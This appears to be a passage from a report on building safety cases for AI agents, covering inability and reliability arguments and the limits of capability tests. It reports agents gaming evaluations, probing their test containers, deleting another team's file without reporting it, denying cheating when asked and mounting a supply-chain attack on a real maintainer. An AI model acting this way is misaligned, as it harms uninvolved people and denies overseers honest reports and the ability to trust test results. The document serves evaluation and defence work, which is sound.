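A developer who knows which step stops an agent may use that to decide whether to release the agent, or which jobs to give it. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers justify such decisions with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to advanced AI and listed four claims a developer could defend: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy although capable of harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Tests of an agent's knowledge bear mostly on the claims about inability and trustworthiness.

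### The two arguments

The inability argument has three premises:

- the agent lacks part X;
- every route to the harm needs X;
- nobody will supply X.

If all three are true, the agent cannot cause the harm. Suppose the second room holds a medicine cabinet that the robot must not open, the only way into the room is through a locked door, and nobody in the house will open that door. Gap never gets through a locked door, so it cannot reach the medicines.

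The reliability argument suits the opposite case, where the robot's job is to fetch the medicines:

- the agent knows parts A to C;
- the job needs only these parts.

A pass alone doesn't show that the developer can trust the robot with the job. A robot that knows how to use the key may still break the door down because that is quicker. To trust it, the developer also has to assume that it will use its knowledge on the job as it did in the test.

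Doubts about separate premises add up. If a developer is 95% sure of each of the three premises in the inability argument, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 15%.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for an inability case about cyberattacks. A developer lists the ways a model could cause unacceptable harm, derives test tasks from each, specifies how to run them, and argues from the results that the model lacks the necessary capabilities. The template makes it easier to see which premise each test supports, but it doesn't produce tests for ways of causing harm that the developer left off the list.

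### Whether the agent lacks the part

A failure supports the claim that an agent lacks X only after the tester has ruled out a faulty task, a poor harness and too small a token budget. An agent may also fail on purpose, in which case its failures don't show what it can do.

Even a long run of failures leaves room for an occasional success, and an attacker can keep trying. If an agent fails 100 independent attempts in a row, its true success rate could still be about 3%, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is just under 5%. An attacker who makes 100 attempts at that rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that the attacker's chance is no more than 10%, the tester needs about 2,840 failures in a row:

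n = 100 × ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 2,843.

Few testers can run a long task that many times, but the logs can partly make up for having fewer runs. If the agent stops at the same obstacle every time and makes the same wrong prediction about it, a gap in its knowledge is a better explanation than bad luck, and the tester can check for that gap with a component test.

### Other routes and outside help

A program can search a generated house for other routes, but it can't do this for a real company's network, because nobody has a complete list of the network's states and actions. On AISI's Zero Energy range, for example, a misconfigured router gave the models a way past the outward-facing machines.

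The premise that nobody will supply X, which the agent lacks, is a claim about people, tools and other agents. A person who can do only the step that stops the agent can complete the attack with the agent's help, though neither could alone. Other agents can also fill gaps. METR, a research group that tests AI models, examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that by pooling their work, the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone.

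A tester can find out how much depends on this premise by supplying X. If Gap reaches the medicines once someone opens the door, the medicines are safe only while the door stays shut. If Gap still fails because it can't open the cabinet either, an accomplice would have to help with both the door and the cabinet. The inability case is stronger when the agent lacks several parts that few people could supply.

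### Safety margins and repeated tests

Developers can allow for some of these weaknesses by leaving a margin. They give the agent more tokens, better tools or more expert help than they expect a real attacker to have, and claim that it can't do the task only if it still fails. They can also retest as models improve. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, did both. It called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computation, and for a buffer of about sixfold before a model reached the dangerous level.

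A safety margin protects only against the kind of change it is measured in. Based on the trend on AISI's 32-step range, Claude Opus 4.6 would have needed more than 400 times its largest token budget to complete all 32 steps on average. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview sometimes finished the range on the largest budget Opus 4.6 had been given. A tenfold margin in tokens would have given a developer no protection against the new model.

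An inability case therefore has to lapse when the model, its tools or its budget changes. This works for a model that the developer runs on its own computers and can withdraw, but it works badly for one whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies if a later test shows that better tools let the model do what it previously couldn't.

### Passes that come from cheating

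The reliability argument starts from passes, but agents often pass by cheating. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The agent clearly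 knew how to free up space, so a component test of that skill would have missed the problem.

Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of models with similar rates is uncertain, but chance can't explain the difference between the highest and lowest rates. Gray Swan pays for the public evaluations itself and sells private ones to developers.

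A low average can hide a high rate of cheating in one kind of task. An agent that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 averages 0.8% across all 25. Gray Swan publishes separate results for each environment, and a developer should look at those for the environment most like the intended job.

The rate also doesn't show what share of passes is false. Suppose an agent passes half its runs and cheats in 8% of all runs, and every cheat succeeds. Then 16% of its passes are false. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured this share directly on cybersecurity challenges, giving 22 models 23 tasks under three prompts and auditing all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, the average model passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes were false. The worst-affected model's pass rate was about five times its rate of honest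 solutions. Models cheated by looking up published solutions online, reading the answer from files in the test's infrastructure, or probing the software container they were running in.

In the DINA model, cheating raises the guessing probability. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent has a part, and the component test for that part has a slip probability of 0.1. With a guessing probability of 0.2, one pass raises the chance that the agent has the part to 82%. If cheating raises the guessing probability to 0.6, the same pass raises that chance only to 60%. Repeating the test doesn't help much if the agent can use the same workaround every time.

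Cheating weakens the inability argument too. An agent that passes a hacking test by reading the answer from the test's infrastructure hasn't shown the skill under test, but it has reached the goal without using that skill.

### Finding and reducing false passes

Telling agents not to cheat reduces false passes but does not eliminate them. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under Kouremetis's strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. But eight models still produced false passes, four cheated more under at least one of the stricter prompts, and models moved from searching the web to probing the infrastructure.

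Asking the agent afterwards is also unreliable. Most of the five frontier models that AISI caught cheating on cyber tasks in July 2026 did not admit it when asked, as Constantin reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). Testers therefore have to read the logs, and they can still miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case of successful cheating that its log-reading tool found, but warns that the tool may have missed others.

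*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) makes cheating easier to detect by planting shortcuts in command-line tasks, so that a program can automatically record whether the agent used one. This measures the agent's willingness to take a known shortcut, but the agent may still find one that nobody planted. After a suspicious pass, the tester can close the shortcut and run the same task again. If the agent then fails, the earlier pass was no evidence that it had the part of the knowledge being tested.

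### Knowledge an agent states but doesn't use

An agent can know that an action is harmful, say so when asked, and take it anyway. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes a cyber test from July 2026 in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted a *supply-chain attack*, one that reaches its target through software the target uses. The model submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no real-world harm. In its reasoning, the model had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

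Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether better information would have stopped it. When an agent's record grows too long for the model to read, the harness replaces it with a summary. The researchers took such a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the model was on the real internet. They then used each edited summary in two ways:

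1. They let the model resume the task for up to 50 turns, with another model simulating the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet.
2. They asked the model directly about the maintainer and about what the task allowed.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would be harmful and outside the task. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. The researchers then added a section to the summary to tell the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples, which is consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 31%.

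Because the model had the same summary in both cases, missing information can't explain the difference between its answers and its actions. The agent had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it when it acted. It would have passed a component test with the question "Would this harm a real person?"

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between answers and behavior in three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

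The direct question may account for part of the difference, since it draws the model's attention to the maintainer. During the task, only 11–57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

When models did consider who the maintainer was, they sometimes reasoned badly. Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments like this one, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and found them in the answers of every model they questioned. They describe this as a form of motivated reasoning, probably in favour of finishing the task, but say that their evidence about its cause in training is indirect.

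Asking an agent about a fact separately shows at most that the knowledge is available to it. To see whether the agent uses that knowledge, an examiner can give it a long task that requires the fact partway through and watch what it does.

### Zero attacks for different reasons

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated cyber challenges, each with a permitted target, to see whether models would attack uninvolved people. Each began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it did not.

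| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

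GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but the score supports a different argument for each. GPT-5.5's zero is mostly evidence of inability, and a small change in circumstances could raise it. Models were held back by problems such as failing to get an email address or create an account on a code-hosting site. A developer who took GPT-5.5's result for restraint would have had no reason to expect its successors' rates of 7% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 32% (GPT-6 Astra). Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that growing capability may partly explain such increases.

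The reasons come from the models' written reasoning, which often mixed several reasons and was sometimes hard to classify. Some models can detect when they are in a test or a simulation, so the low rates of the newer Anthropic models and the high rate of GPT-6 Astra may not carry over to real work. A useful next test would remove the practical barriers, for example by giving the agent a working email account inside the simulation. If GPT-5.5 still made no attempt, that would be better evidence of restraint.

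### From the test to the job

Test conditions can make an agent look more dangerous than it would be in use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of AISI's 43 runs. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general releases. The result is therefore evidence about the model without those safeguards, and a developer needs another test to find how often the model takes such actions with them on.

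The job can also bring out behaviour that a test of a single agent misses. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, using six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and 94% cheated when the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. A low cheating rate for one agent working alone is therefore weak evidence that agents will rarely cheat in a team that shares its work.

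The premise that the job needs only parts A to C is also rarely true, because the job usually requires combining them, and an agent can have every part and still fail to do that. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) found this pattern in a review of 27 papers on agent failures.

### Whether the theorems can define a safe region

Lu and colleagues write that their results enable "the certifiable deployment of general agents" by locating transitions where planning is reliable. A developer could then let an agent act freely among certified transitions and keep it away from the rest. This would justify much more trust than a list of passed tasks, but the guarantee depends on conditions that few workplaces meet.

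A robot on a fixed production line comes close to having a finite list of states, each of which it can observe fully. An agent that books travel doesn't, because it can't see how many other people are trying to buy the last seat, and nobody can list every situation a website might present.

A certificate needs a reference value for each transition, and it holds only while the true probability stays the same. Suppose a certificate guarantees that the robot's prediction of how often a lock turns is within 0.031 of the true rate, 0.73. If wear lowers the true rate to 0.63, the old prediction could be off by as much as 0.131, and someone would have to measure the lock again to find out.

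The condition that every state can be reached from every other is especially problematic for safety, because it implies that the agent can undo any mistake. The condition fails if the agent can delete a file that has no backup or give a patient the wrong medicine, and these are the accidents a developer most wants to prevent.

A certificate also covers only one outcome of an action. The robot may have a certificate for "turning the key opens the lock" and none for "turning the key snaps it". To keep an agent inside a certified region, the developer has to make sure that no outcome of any permitted action leads outside it. Small risks add up over long jobs. If each move has a 0.1% chance of leading to an uncertified state, the robot has a 63% chance of leaving the region within 1,000 moves.

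And a certificate for accurate predictions doesn't guarantee good conduct. Mythos 5 could predict the harm and attacked anyway.

Within these limits, certificates could still help with machinery whose behaviour engineers have measured. A monitor could check each planned action against the certified list and hand control to a person if the action isn't on it. The developer would then rely on the monitor and the person as well as the agent's knowledge.

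### What to test after each result

| Result | What it supports | What it doesn't support | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent repeatedly fails a component test for X | This version lacks X with these tools and this budget | The harm is out of reach | Raise the budget, then supply X and see how far the agent gets |
| It still fails when given X | At least one more obstacle remains on the routes it tried | No other route exists | Add expert help and other tools; repeat for each new version |
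| It passes every component test but fails the whole task | It can't yet complete the task under these conditions | It would fail with a better harness or a helper | Check the task and grader, then supply intermediate results |
| It passes the whole task | It has some way of succeeding | It used the intended knowledge | Read the log, close any shortcut and run the task again |
| It passes many fresh variants without cheating | It has the parts and can combine them in this setting | It will do the same in a team, or over a longer job | Run it with the harness, colleagues and length of the real job |
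| It says, when asked, that an action is harmful | The knowledge is available | It will act on that knowledge | Put the same fact into a long task and watch what it does |
| It takes no harmful action in a test | Harmful actions are uncommon under those conditions | It is showing restraint | Remove the practical barriers in a simulation |
| It earns a certificate for a transition | Its choices imply an accurate probability for that outcome | Other outcomes of the action are safe, or the environment will stay the same | Test the other outcomes, and measure again after any change |
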